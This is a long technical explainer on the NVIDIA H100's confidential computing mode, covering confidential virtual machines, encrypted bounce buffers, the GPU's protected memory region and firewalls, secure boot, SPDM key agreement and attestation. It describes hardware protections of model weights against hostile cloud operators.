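# NVIDIA H100 confidential computing mode and its encrypted bounce buffers

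## Why a GPU cannot simply be attached to a confidential virtual machine

The NVIDIA H100 is a data-centre GPU, a chip that runs the large parallel calculations used in machine learning. Its confidential computing mode lets a customer use the chip on a rented server while hardware keeps the server's operator from reading or altering the customer's code and data. NVIDIA says the H100 was the first GPU to support this. The version history in NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), dates early access to July 2023 and general access to February 2024.

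The H100's confidential computing mode works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the server's main processor protects from the host's operator and software. The processor does this partly by keeping devices out of the CVM's memory, but a GPU needs access to the data there. Most of the mode's design follows from this conflict.

Suppose a company rents a server with an H100 to run a language model it has trained, and wants to keep the weights secret. It can encrypt the weights on disk and encrypt its customers' connections, but neither measure protects the data while the model is running. On an ordinary server, the prompts, generated text and weights sit in the host's memory and cross to the GPU unencrypted, so anyone with enough privilege can copy them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out. Data can leak even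 if the operator is honest. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's version of confidential computing, mentions software bugs, malicious insiders and stray crash dumps, and adds that such leaks often leave no trace. People already run models under confidential computing. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) served two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, from a single H100 in confidential mode.

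### What the processor protects, and what the hypervisor keeps

Cloud providers use a hypervisor to split a server into virtual machines and allocate processor time and memory to them. Processors have traditionally let more privileged software access everything that belongs to less privileged software, so an ordinary hypervisor can read the data of any virtual machine it runs. With a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the hypervisor still decides when the machine runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read the contents of that memory.

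The H100 relies on either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX for this. On AMD processors, an engine in each memory controller encrypts the CVM's data on its way to the memory chips, using a random key that the hardware assigns when the machine boots. Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from overwriting a page, or from restoring an old copy of the ciphertext so that the CVM works on stale data. AMD therefore added a reverse map table, which records the owner of each 4 KB page of memory in a 16-byte entry. The hypervisor can assign a page to a CVM only through a special instruction, and the processor raises a fault if the hypervisor later tries to write to that page. The hardware makes the same ownership check when a device tries to access memory.

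*Intel TDX Demystified* (2024) describes how Intel places the TDX module, a small piece of Intel-signed software, between the host and the CVM and combines it with memory encryption and access control. Hansen (2021), correcting a proposed patch on the Linux kernel mailing list, pointed out that a TDX host can write freely to a CVM's private memory. TDX only prevents the CVM from using what the host wrote.

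A CVM has to exchange data with the outside, so both designs let it open some of its pages to the host and to devices. These pages are called shared memory, and the rest, which only the CVM can read, are private memory. The CVM marks a page as private or shared with a bit in its page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. Under TDX all memory starts out private, and drivers convert the pages they need to share. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* warns programmers that the hypervisor fully controls the contents of shared pages and that sensitive data does not belong there.

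The hypervisor keeps a good deal of power even so. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, list what a misbehaving host can do to a CVM:

- It can create, pause or destroy the machine, and starve it of processor time, memory or network bandwidth.
- It supplies the firmware and kernel that the machine boots from. The owner should not rely on these before attestation, a cryptographic check of what is actually running.
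- It can feed the machine malformed input, or well-formed input with a harmful value, such as a false time of day.
- It controls all data in transit between the machine and its devices, and can read that data, change it or substitute an older version.

The last power is the one that matters most for a GPU.

### How a GPU reaches memory

The H100 connects to the processor over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion devices. The processor can address a PCIe device's registers and memory as if they were part of its own memory. The device can also read and write system memory without the processor copying the data. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and large transfers normally use it. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses that devices use and limits which memory they can access.

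*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how a program copies data to an ordinary NVIDIA GPU. The software that manages the GPU writes a group of commands, including the source and destination addresses, into a buffer in system memory. It then updates a register on the GPU to signal that commands are waiting. The GPU's command processor fetches them and passes the addresses to a copy engine, which pulls the data across the bus by DMA. Launching a calculation works in much the same way, except that the commands give the location of the code and its parameters. Because the GPU reads its commands as well as its data from system memory, an attacker who can edit the command buffer can make it run the wrong code.

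In a cloud, the hypervisor can give a virtual machine a whole physical GPU, which is called pass-through. Only the NVIDIA driver inside that virtual machine then uses the GPU. If the virtual machine is an ordinary one, the GPU can reach its memory within the limits that the hypervisor has set in the IOMMU. For a CVM, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, SEV-SNP and TDX add a stricter limit, letting the GPU reach only the pages that the CVM has marked as shared.

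### Why ciphertext is enough for a disk

For the company in the example, the H100's copy engine therefore cannot fetch the weights from where they are. The processor blocks this access even if the GPU is genuine and correctly assigned. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* specifies that, under AMD's scheme, every DMA operation inside the CVM must use shared memory.

Linux already had a workaround for this, called bounce buffering, which predates confidential computing. When servers grew past 4 GiB of memory, some devices could still handle only 32-bit addresses and could not reach memory above that limit. The kernel gave these devices a temporary buffer in lower memory, and the processor copied data between that buffer and its real location. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb*, Linux CVMs now force all device DMA through such buffers and place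 them in shared memory, so existing drivers work without modification.

Bounce buffers work, but copying data into them does not keep it secret. The processor decrypts a private page as it reads it, then writes the result into a page that the hypervisor can also read. This is acceptable for network cards and disks because the CVM has usually encrypted their data beforehand. Network traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and Linux disks with LUKS, a standard format for disk encryption. A network card can forward a packet, and a disk can store a block, without decrypting it.

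A GPU can process code and data only once they are in plaintext in its own memory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). If a company attached an ordinary GPU to its CVM and relied on plain bounce buffers, its model weights would pass unencrypted through pages open to the hypervisor and then over a bus that someone could tap. The weights would still be exposed once they reached the GPU because, as Gu and colleagues note, host administrators can normally read and change both the GPU's registers and its memory over PCIe.

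The CVM could encrypt the weights before copying them out, as it does for a disk, but this helps only if the GPU has the key, has hardware that can decrypt fast enough, and can store the plaintext where the host can't reach it. The CVM also needs evidence that it is sharing the key with a real NVIDIA chip running proper firmware, since the hypervisor sits between the two and could impersonate the GPU. Software inside the CVM can't supply all of this alone, so the H100 needed changes to its hardware and firmware.

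### The attackers NVIDIA had in mind

The extent of those changes depends on what the attacker can do. Nertney and Mandakolathur set out three goals: the host should not be able to read the code and data in the virtual machine, the host should not be able to alter them, and interposers (devices spliced into the PCIe or memory bus) should not be able to leak them. Engineers routinely use PCIe analysers to debug new hardware, and the same equipment can secretly record a tenant's traffic, so NVIDIA treats this as a basic attack that the design has to withstand.

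The white paper also treats software attacks, cryptographic attacks, software rollbacks, and replays as in scope. In a software rollback, the attacker reinstalls an older version, typically one with a known flaw. In a replay, the attacker records a valid encrypted message and sends it again later. Even if the attacker can't decrypt the message, a second copy of an old command or block of data could corrupt a calculation. Because encryption alone doesn't prevent this, the receiver also needs a way to detect altered or repeated messages.

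NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. The first exclusion is hard to avoid because an operator who owns the building can always cut the power. The design can still ensure that the operator gains no data that way. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe temporary keys that the hypervisor cannot reach and that the system destroys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The second exclusion is less clearly defined. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 feature lists "physical attacks" without qualification among the threats covered, while the white paper lists only "basic" ones. Gu and colleagues give the clearest example of an excluded attack, which is opening the chip package to probe its internal connections or the memory stacked beside the processor. This would be difficult and would quite likely destroy the chip.

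NVIDIA's stated aim of resisting interposers on the memory bus looks less achievable, because the GPU cannot protect the server's main memory. That protection comes from AMD's or Intel's processor. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, attacks recent servers through an interposer on their DDR5 memory. Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this type, so on an Intel host NVIDIA's aim depends on a defense that Intel does not promise.

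Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University describe the attacker's powers in more detail than NVIDIA does. NVIDIA publishes only high-level descriptions of the H100's internals and keeps most of the firmware closed. The team therefore modified the open-source drivers to log the drivers' activity, intercepted calls from the closed libraries, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their account of the GPU's internals is partly inferred, as they note in places.

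The attacker in this threat model controls the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, and can watch or change traffic between the processor and the GPU. A hostile operator could also flash the GPU's VBIOS (the firmware that starts the card), install other firmware, reassign the GPU from one CVM to another, detach and reattach it, or remove it from the server. The operator can also access some of the GPU's configuration through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer used to administer the server remotely. These are all normal maintenance operations in a data centre, so NVIDIA could not simply forbid them. The design has to make them harmless, for instance by wiping the GPU before it is assigned to the next tenant.

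The CVM is a trusted part of the system. It holds all the sensitive data before any of it reaches the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the CVM therefore also defeats the GPU's protections. Gu and colleagues cite many published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Earlier designs and the H100's answer

Academic researchers had proposed confidential GPUs well before the H100. In Graviton, Volos and colleagues redesigned the GPU's command processor but had to emulate the new hardware. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) described HIX, a system that left the GPU unchanged and emulated changes to the processor and the PCIe system. HIX did not protect against physical attacks on the bus. Neither group could put its protections inside a real GPU, because only NVIDIA could change NVIDIA's chips and signed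 firmware.

The H100 follows the processor's rule and never accesses a private page. Hardware on the GPU blocks the host from part of the GPU's memory, called the compute protected region, and plaintext stays inside that region. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and the customer can check a signed report of the GPU's firmware and configuration before running anything on it. To send the weights, the driver encrypts them in private memory and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer in shared memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks it for tampering, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way in reverse, and the commands and GPU programs that cross the bus are also encrypted and signed. Newer PCIe standards called TDISP and IDE can let a device access private memory directly, but NVIDIA's GPUs support this only from Blackwell,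 the generation after the H100's.

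## The protected memory region inside the GPU and the barriers around it

When the H100 starts in confidential mode, most of its memory goes into the compute protected region (CPR) and a small part stays unprotected. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), describes this split but gives no figures. NVIDIA's patent application *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023) gives 95% and 5% as an example, which would leave 4 GB unprotected on an 80 GB H100. However, the application covers a family of possible designs and doesn't tie this example to the H100. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, a tenant can find the actual size of the secure memory in the GPU's attestation report.

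The CPR holds whatever the GPU needs in readable form, including the weights, users' prompts, results and GPU programs. The unprotected part of the GPU's memory is for ciphertext. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, it holds encrypted command buffers and encrypted data in transit between GPUs. The patent application adds encrypted GPU programs and some of the driver's data structures. Anything outside the GPU can read or write this part. It has to stay open because other devices can't write into the CPR and need somewhere to deliver ciphertext.

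### An idea from film playback

NVIDIA had already solved a similar problem for film studios. A PC that plays a protected film has to decrypt and decode it, and studios don't want viewers to copy the decoded frames. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore keep those frames in an area of memory called the video protected region. A GPU contains several engines, units that each do one kind of job, such as calculating or copying. If an engine reads from the video protected region and then tries to write anywhere else, the hardware raises a fault. The only exception is a secured display engine, which sends the frames to the screen over HDMI or DisplayPort.

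The film studio and the cloud tenant both need the GPU to keep data from whoever controls the computer. When confidential computing appeared, a few people at NVIDIA asked whether they could reuse the video protected region or something like it. They found that Ampere, the generation before the H100's Hopper, already had enough of the parts for a limited version. New firmware could set aside an enclave in GPU memory and apply much the same rule, but with SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, as the exception instead of the display engine. Only SEC2 could read from the enclave and write outside it, and it encrypted the data first.

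NVIDIA named this feature Ampere Protected Memory to avoid confusion with full confidential computing. Microsoft, which worked with NVIDIA on it, describes it as a new mode of the A100 GPU that designates a protected region in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in the same package as the GPU chip. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud date a limited preview on Microsoft's Azure cloud to spring 2022. The preview ran the A100 with a virtual machine that used a virtual security chip to record its start-up, rather than with a CVM, and the GPU could only partially attest to its own state.

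The larger gaps were in the GPU itself. Ampere Protected Memory kept a customer's data secret but not the customer's code, so an attacker could still read the programs that ran on the GPU. It also didn't protect the integrity of either, so an attacker could alter the code or the data and make the GPU produce wrong answers. The film rule limits where data can go and was never meant to prevent tampering. A studio loses little if viewers corrupt the picture on their own screens, but a company that sells answers from a language model has much more to lose if someone tampers with them.

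Closing these gaps required new hardware. NVIDIA's confidential computing group asked for it late in the H100's development, and the chip teams managed to add it. The section on barriers below describes one of the additions, a filter on the GPU's control registers.

### Which engines can cross the boundary

Under the H100's modified version of the film rule, an engine that reads protected memory can't write outside it unless hardware encrypts the output. Suppose a stray pointer in the company's GPU program directs some of the weights to unprotected memory. The GPU's memory management unit, which checks the addresses that engines use, raises a fault and blocks the write. According to NVIDIA's patent application, one reason for the restriction is that nobody then has to prove the software free of bugs before trusting it with secrets.

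The sources differ on how strict the rule is for compute engines, the units that run the customer's programs. In the patent application, the restriction starts once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, and some passages mention only writing. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a tighter rule, under which compute engines can neither read nor write outside the CPR. Gu and colleagues also describe a ban on both, but it begins after the engine first accesses the CPR. A ban on reading matters for integrity because a compute engine that took its input from unprotected memory could read false data or an altered program left there by the host.

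Data moves into and out of the CPR mainly through the copy engines. They encrypt any data that leaves the CPR, and they decrypt and check any data that enters it. If the source and destination are on the same side of the boundary, they can copy the data in plaintext. In the patent application, hardware logic enforces these rules, so software cannot request an unencrypted copy out of the CPR.

The application also describes a second closed area, the access-controlled region, which belongs to the GPU's trusted firmware and hardware. Programs from the CVM can use the CPR but can't reach this area. That would protect the GPU's own secrets from a malicious tenant, who can run any program on the GPU.

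### The copy engines and the three small processors

Three small processors on the chip share the security work with the copy engines. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Gu and colleagues, who describe the following roles:

- The copy engines have AES hardware to encrypt and decrypt the data they move. Each logical copy engine takes orders from software and directs physical copy engines, which do the moving. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers, each with its own keys.
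- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. It initializes the chip, allocates resources and holds the GPU's end of the key agreement with the CVM. It has AES hardware too, and communicates only with the part of the NVIDIA driver that runs in the CVM's operating system kernel.
- SEC2, also called the Secure Processor, specializes in security tasks. It wipes memory that a program has finished with, verifies signed commands, and decrypts some of the data that arrives from the CVM. Drivers inside ordinary applications can use it, as well as those in the kernel.
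- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the signatures on the GSP's firmware before letting it run.

The A100 already had SEC2, which Gu and colleagues describe as a processor designed specifically for confidential computing, but its role seems to have changed on the H100. On the A100, SEC2 encrypted everything that left the enclave. Gu and colleagues report that on the H100 it can decrypt and verify data but not encrypt it. The copy engines and the GSP now encrypt outgoing data. Some passages of NVIDIA's patent application still describe the secure processor encrypting results for the CVM, so the patents may not accurately describe the chip NVIDIA built.

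This uncertainty extends to whether the FSP or SEC2 switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said in their 2023 talk that the FSP did both. The H100 diagrams in the slides are consistent with this, as they include the FSP but not SEC2. The patent application assigns both functions to a "secure processor", which it links to SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2, though they acknowledge that the details are unclear, and suspect that NVIDIA moved these functions between processors as its designs changed. The identity certificate they retrieved from the GPU points to neither processor, because it corresponds to the GSP's permanent start-up code.

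NVIDIA has not explained how the copy engine and SEC2 work together. When a user asked in *About CE and SEC2*, a thread on its developer forum, the reply was that these are internal names for parts of the silicon and that NVIDIA does not document them further. Gu and colleagues argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the boundary that the customer has to trust. This seems right for a tenant deciding whether to use the GPU. The answer would matter more to someone trying to work out what an attacker could do with a flaw in one processor's firmware.

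### Barriers against the host and other GPUs

The rule about engines stops data from leaking out of the CPR. The H100 also needs barriers against outside access, and the most obvious route is PCIe. The host normally accesses the GPU's registers and memory through windows called base address registers (BARs).

In confidential mode, a PCIe firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the whole CPR and most registers. NVIDIA's patent application lists several routes into GPU memory that the design has to close, including the BAR1 and BAR2 windows and an interface called PRAMIN. The GPU's firmware sets up the firewall at start-up, before enabling PCIe. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the attestation report covers the state of the firewall, so the tenant can check that it is in place.

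The firewall also blocks the tenant's own driver from accessing the CPR directly. Although the driver runs inside the CVM, its requests reach the GPU over the same bus as the host's. Gu and colleagues found that, because the firewall blocks BAR2 access to the CPR, the driver sends its own small memory transfers, encrypted, through shared memory and the GSP instead.

BAR0 is harder to secure because it exposes the GPU's control registers. A hostile host could use some of them to undermine the GPU's protections. But the host needs others for basic management, such as resetting the GPU between tenants, so NVIDIA couldn't block BAR0 entirely. It built the BAR0 decoupler, new hardware that lets the host see only some of the registers.

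An NVLink firewall blocks other GPUs from accessing the CPR over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show that one server can host confidential and ordinary virtual machines side by side, each with its own GPUs. Without the firewall, a neighbouring GPU might be able to read the weights over NVLink, bypassing PCIe.

In Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's design, the NVLink firewall also applied between two GPUs working for the same CVM. The sending GPU's copy engine encrypted the data and wrote it to the receiving GPU's unprotected memory, and the receiving GPU's copy engine then decrypted it into the CPR. NVIDIA's current eight-GPU mode for Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted. The evidence for the firewall comes from NVIDIA alone. Gu and colleagues could pass only one GPU to a CVM on their server, and they report no test of the firewall.

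The baseboard management controller can reach the GPU without going through the CPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode closes any of the controller's paths that could reach tenant data and limits the others to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables the performance counters, which could reveal something about the tenant's work, and JTAG, a standard interface for debugging chips.

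### What the host can still read

To measure how much the BAR0 decoupler hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all of BAR0, as a hostile host might, and ran it on an H100 in ordinary and confidential modes. The program read the 16 MB region four bytes at a time, for a total of 4,194,304 reads in each mode.

| What the read returned | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
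| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042 in confidential mode, a drop of 99.7%. In the slides for their conference talk, Gu and colleagues say that the decoupler hides 99.78% of the control registers. The 99.7% figure is fairer because it leaves out addresses that returned an error in ordinary mode as well. Most addresses did, and there may never have been a readable register behind them.

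The danger of the remaining 1,042 fields is harder to judge because NVIDIA doesn't publish the meaning of its control registers, and only a few of them appear in its open-source driver and tools. A field that still returns a value might hold a model number or reveal something about what the tenant is running. In a separate experiment, the team found one small leak through BAR0, where a pointer changes whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. They consider the risk low because faults are rare. They want NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

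The zeros are also ambiguous, because a register that returns zero could be hidden, nonexistent, or holding a value of zero at that moment. The program only read the registers and never tried to change them, so it can't rule out that some, including those that look empty, still accept commands from the host. Such access could matter more for the integrity of the tenant's work than what the host can read.

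### Plaintext in the GPU's memory

Inside the CPR, the compute engines run plaintext code on plaintext data, and the weights sit unencrypted in the HBM. NVIDIA accepts this because the GPU chip and the HBM share a single package, as Nertney (2023) notes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. The HBM therefore has no exposed connection for an interposer like the one that TEE.fail used on a server's main memory. NVIDIA describes it as "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools", which is a fairly modest claim. Leaving the data unencrypted saves time because the GPU doesn't have to encrypt and decrypt whenever it uses its own memory. NVIDIA says that raw computing speed and memory bandwidth match those of ordinary mode, and that the slowdown comes from exchanging data with the CVM. However, the weights have no second layer of protection. An attacker who managed to probe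 the memory inside the package could read them directly, though NVIDIA's threat model excludes this. The threat model does cover attackers who use only software, and a flaw in the firewalls would expose the same plaintext to them.

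## Starting the GPU, checking its identity and agreeing on keys

The operator of the rented server switches the H100 into confidential mode, resets it and assigns it to the company's CVM. The company doesn't trust the operator, so the GPU has to start in a clean and correct state whatever the operator did to it beforehand. The CVM also needs a way to check that it did.

Nertney and Mandakolathur divide the process into eight steps. The operator turns on the mode and resets the GPU, and the GPU's firmware then prepares it automatically. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and the customer checks an attestation report. Programs can then run under CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its GPUs. The last step cleans up the GPU before the CVM shuts down.

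NVIDIA's white papers rarely give much more detail than this. Gu and colleagues worked out many of the missing details, though they could observe only the driver's side of each exchange.

### Clearing the GPU

The operator can request confidential mode with a command over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a small permanent memory on the card and applies it at the next function-level reset (FLR), which restarts one PCIe device without restarting the server. Nertney describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory during this reset until the firmware has erased that memory. The firmware also clears the registers and the small working memories on the chip.

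The lock defends against cold boot attacks, in which an attacker restarts a machine and reads what the previous user left in memory. If the operator resets the GPU during the company's job to try to copy the weights, the memory should stay locked until the weights are erased. According to Gu and colleagues' reading of NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the memory becomes visible on the bus again.

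### Checking the firmware

The GPU's firmware does the erasing, so an operator who could install different firmware could skip it. The H100 guards against this with secure boot. NVIDIA signs each piece of firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it. Once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

The checks start from a component whose code nobody can change, and each component then verifies the next. An answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* gives the order as an external security chip (if the system has one), then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Gu and colleagues identify the external chip as Microchip's CEC1736 and report that both it and the FSP's permanent start-up code check the FSP's firmware.

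The GSP's firmware usually comes bundled with the driver, which lets NVIDIA update both together. However, it means that the firmware has to pass through memory that the host can alter. Gu and colleagues traced the following sequence:

1. The driver unpacks two pieces of firmware into unprotected system memory. One is a small loader called the GSP First Mutable Code (GSP-FMC), and the other is the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM), which manages the GPU once it is running. The driver also calculates how much GPU memory they will need.
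2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, along with its cryptographic hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and lets it run.
4. The loader sets aside memory on the GPU, copies the resource manager into it and verifies that copy.
5. The loader starts the resource manager on the GSP.

The GPU copies each piece of firmware from system memory before verifying it. If it verified the firmware first, the host could swap in a different version before the GPU copied it.

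The part of this sequence that involves the driver is well supported. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same exchange, in which the driver waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot and then sends it a single message. How SEC2 starts is less clear. The forum answer implies that the GSP starts it, but this happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues couldn't observe it. They also found signs in the driver's code that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP instead.

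Signatures alone don't stop a software rollback, because NVIDIA signed the old versions too. Nertney says NVIDIA added the external chip in the Ampere generation partly to check whether firmware had been revoked. The company still needs attestation to learn exactly which versions its GPU is running.

### Agreeing on a secret

The driver and the GPU next need to establish a shared secret, even though the hypervisor can read and change every message between them. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a computer authenticate a hardware component and agree on keys with it. Part of the NVIDIA kernel driver in the CVM acts as the requester, which opens the session, and the GSP runs the responder.

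The secret comes from a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides use a public prime number *p* and a public number *g*. The driver picks a random secret *a* and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The GPU picks its own secret *b* and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same value:

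(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

The hypervisor sees both messages, so the method is secure only if it is infeasible to calculate the result from them without *a* or *b*. Many systems now do the equivalent calculation with points on an elliptic curve. NVIDIA doesn't specify in its white papers which version the H100 uses.

Diffie-Hellman alone doesn't show who is at the other end. The hypervisor could run one exchange with the driver while posing as the GPU, and another with the GPU while posing as the driver. It would then share a secret with each and could read everything it relayed. SPDM counters this by having the device sign the exchange with a key certified as its own, which an impostor doesn't have.

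Gu and colleagues call the result the master secret. They are inconsistent about when the two sides agree on it. In one passage they place the session before the resource manager launches, but in another they write that the GSP begins the negotiation once the resource manager is running.

### The 44 keys

NVIDIA's white papers mention only a shared session key. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU derive a set of keys from the master secret and use different ones for different kinds of traffic.

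| Unit on the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | Commands from the driver and replies to it, with one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP, with one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults sent to the CVM, with one key for replayable faults and one for non-replayable faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work submitted to SEC2, with an encryption key and a signing key each for user programs and the kernel | 4 |
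| SEC2 | Instructions to wipe memory, with an encryption key and a signing key | 2 |
| Copy engines | Data moved by eight logical copy engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for user programs and the kernel (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

This list is better supported than the team's account of the GPU's internals, because the keys appear by name in the driver's open-source code. It also fits their finding that SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, since all six of SEC2's keys protect traffic from the CVM to the GPU. The signing keys are for HMAC, which uses a secret key to produce a tag. SEC2 can recompute the tag to check that nobody has changed a command.

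Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. For instance, an attacker who obtained a key for user programs couldn't use it to forge the kernel's instructions to wipe memory. Because each direction has its own key, the driver and a copy engine also never encrypt under the same key. This makes it easier to avoid repeating an initialization vector under one key, which is dangerous in AES-GCM, the encryption method that protects the data.

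The CUDA software inside each ordinary program in the CVM gets its keys from the kernel driver instead of negotiating them itself. The driver is therefore responsible for every key on the CVM's side.

### How the GPU proves its identity

The CVM now has a private channel to the GPU, but it still needs to check that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured. The check relies on a private key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each H100 during manufacturing. Nertney says that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the fused key.

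The fused key identifies the GPU but doesn't sign attestation reports directly. The GPU signs them with an attestation key, which it creates at each full reset of the chip. Gu and colleagues report that it creates this key by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, a short value that changes if the firmware changes, so a GPU that started with altered firmware should end up with a different attestation key.

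A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA:

- The root certificate belongs to NVIDIA's certificate authority, and everything else depends on it.
- The model certificate and the provisioner certificate link the root to the individual GPU.
- The device identity certificate vouches for the fused key.
- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key, and the fused key signs it.

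A program called a verifier checks all this. It gets the last two certificates from the GPU and the others from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It then checks the signatures and queries an NVIDIA online service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked. If NVIDIA learns that a particular GPU's key has leaked, it can revoke that GPU's certificate without affecting other GPUs.

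### What the attestation report contains

The verifier next requests the attestation report and sends a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in the signed report. If the hypervisor substitutes an old report from when the GPU ran better firmware, the nonce won't match. A developer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, describes the request passing from NVIDIA's management library to the driver and then to the GSP, which returns the signed measurements over SPDM.

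The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration. The GPU stores the measurements in dedicated hardware that lets firmware add to a record but not overwrite it. A component that misbehaves after start-up therefore shouldn't be able to erase earlier measurements.

The GPU measures selected high-value registers and shows that the set-up for confidential mode finished as expected. Measuring every register and all its memory would be ideal, but NVIDIA considered this impractical because there is too much to measure and the correct values would be too hard to produce. The attestation report therefore can't rule out a problem in something that NVIDIA left out.

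NVIDIA publishes files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which list the correct values for the hashes in the report. It releases the driver and the VBIOS separately, so each has its own file. The verifier reads the two version numbers from the report, downloads the matching files and checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, again using its own copy of the root certificate. It then compares each hash with the values NVIDIA allows and fails the GPU if any hash doesn't match.

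The GPU also logs security events, errors and the policies the user has set. These records have no single correct value that NVIDIA could know in advance, so the CVM has to judge them itself.

### Local and remote verifiers

The company can run the verifier inside its CVM or use one elsewhere. NVIDIA's open-source local verifier does all the checks itself but still contacts NVIDIA for the reference values and revocation status. A site with no internet connection can use stored copies of both. Nertney warns that stored revocation data can go out of date, so the verifier might accept a GPU that NVIDIA has since revoked.

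The remote option is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The CVM sends it the report, the certificates and the nonce over an encrypted connection. The service does the comparison and returns a signed token with the result. The signing certificate lasts only 24 hours, and the token has its own expiry time. To catch replays, the service stores each nonce with a hash of the GPU's public key for 24 hours. It keeps this record in the memory of one server instance, so Nertney promises only that the same instance will reject a repeat.

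Either way, the company decides what to do with the result. For example, it might reject a driver version that NVIDIA still accepts. The remote service's policy can accept known mismatches, so a customer with strict requirements should know what the policy allows as well as whether the GPU passed.

Nertney (2023) expects most users to choose the remote service. A local verifier's result is only convincing to people who already trust the CVM it runs in, whereas anyone with NVIDIA's public keys can check the remote service's token. However, customers who use the remote service rely on NVIDIA for the verdict as well as the reference values. I expect this to matter little for most companies, since a dishonest NVIDIA could defeat the local verifier too.

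### What a pass proves

Passing attestation shows that a chip with an NVIDIA-certified key signed a fresh report, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the chip, and that the measured firmware and settings match values NVIDIA approved. This rules out many things an operator could try, such as substituting a fake GPU, leaving confidential mode off or loading an old driver that NVIDIA rejects.

Attestation lets the company rely on NVIDIA's account of the GPU instead of the operator's, but it doesn't show that the approved firmware is secure. Most of that firmware is closed, so the company can't inspect it or work out independently what the hashes should be. If NVIDIA signed firmware with a hidden flaw and published matching reference values, every check would succeed. The company also has to trust that NVIDIA destroyed its copies of the fused keys and that nobody has stolen its signing keys.

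### Letting programs run

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software, a GPU that passes doesn't become ready automatically. The user, or the software that manages the CVM, must set it to the ready state with a separate command before it will accept work.

The customer decides whether to mark the GPU as ready, and may have requirements beyond NVIDIA's. A carelessly written start-up script could presumably mark it as ready without checking anything, so the ready state is poor evidence for an outsider, who should ask for the attestation result itself.

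NVIDIA's operations guide warns that if an administrator turns off the ready state after attestation, the driver will not load until the whole virtual machine is reset. Google Cloud gives its customers similar advice and tells them to set the ready state again after every reboot.

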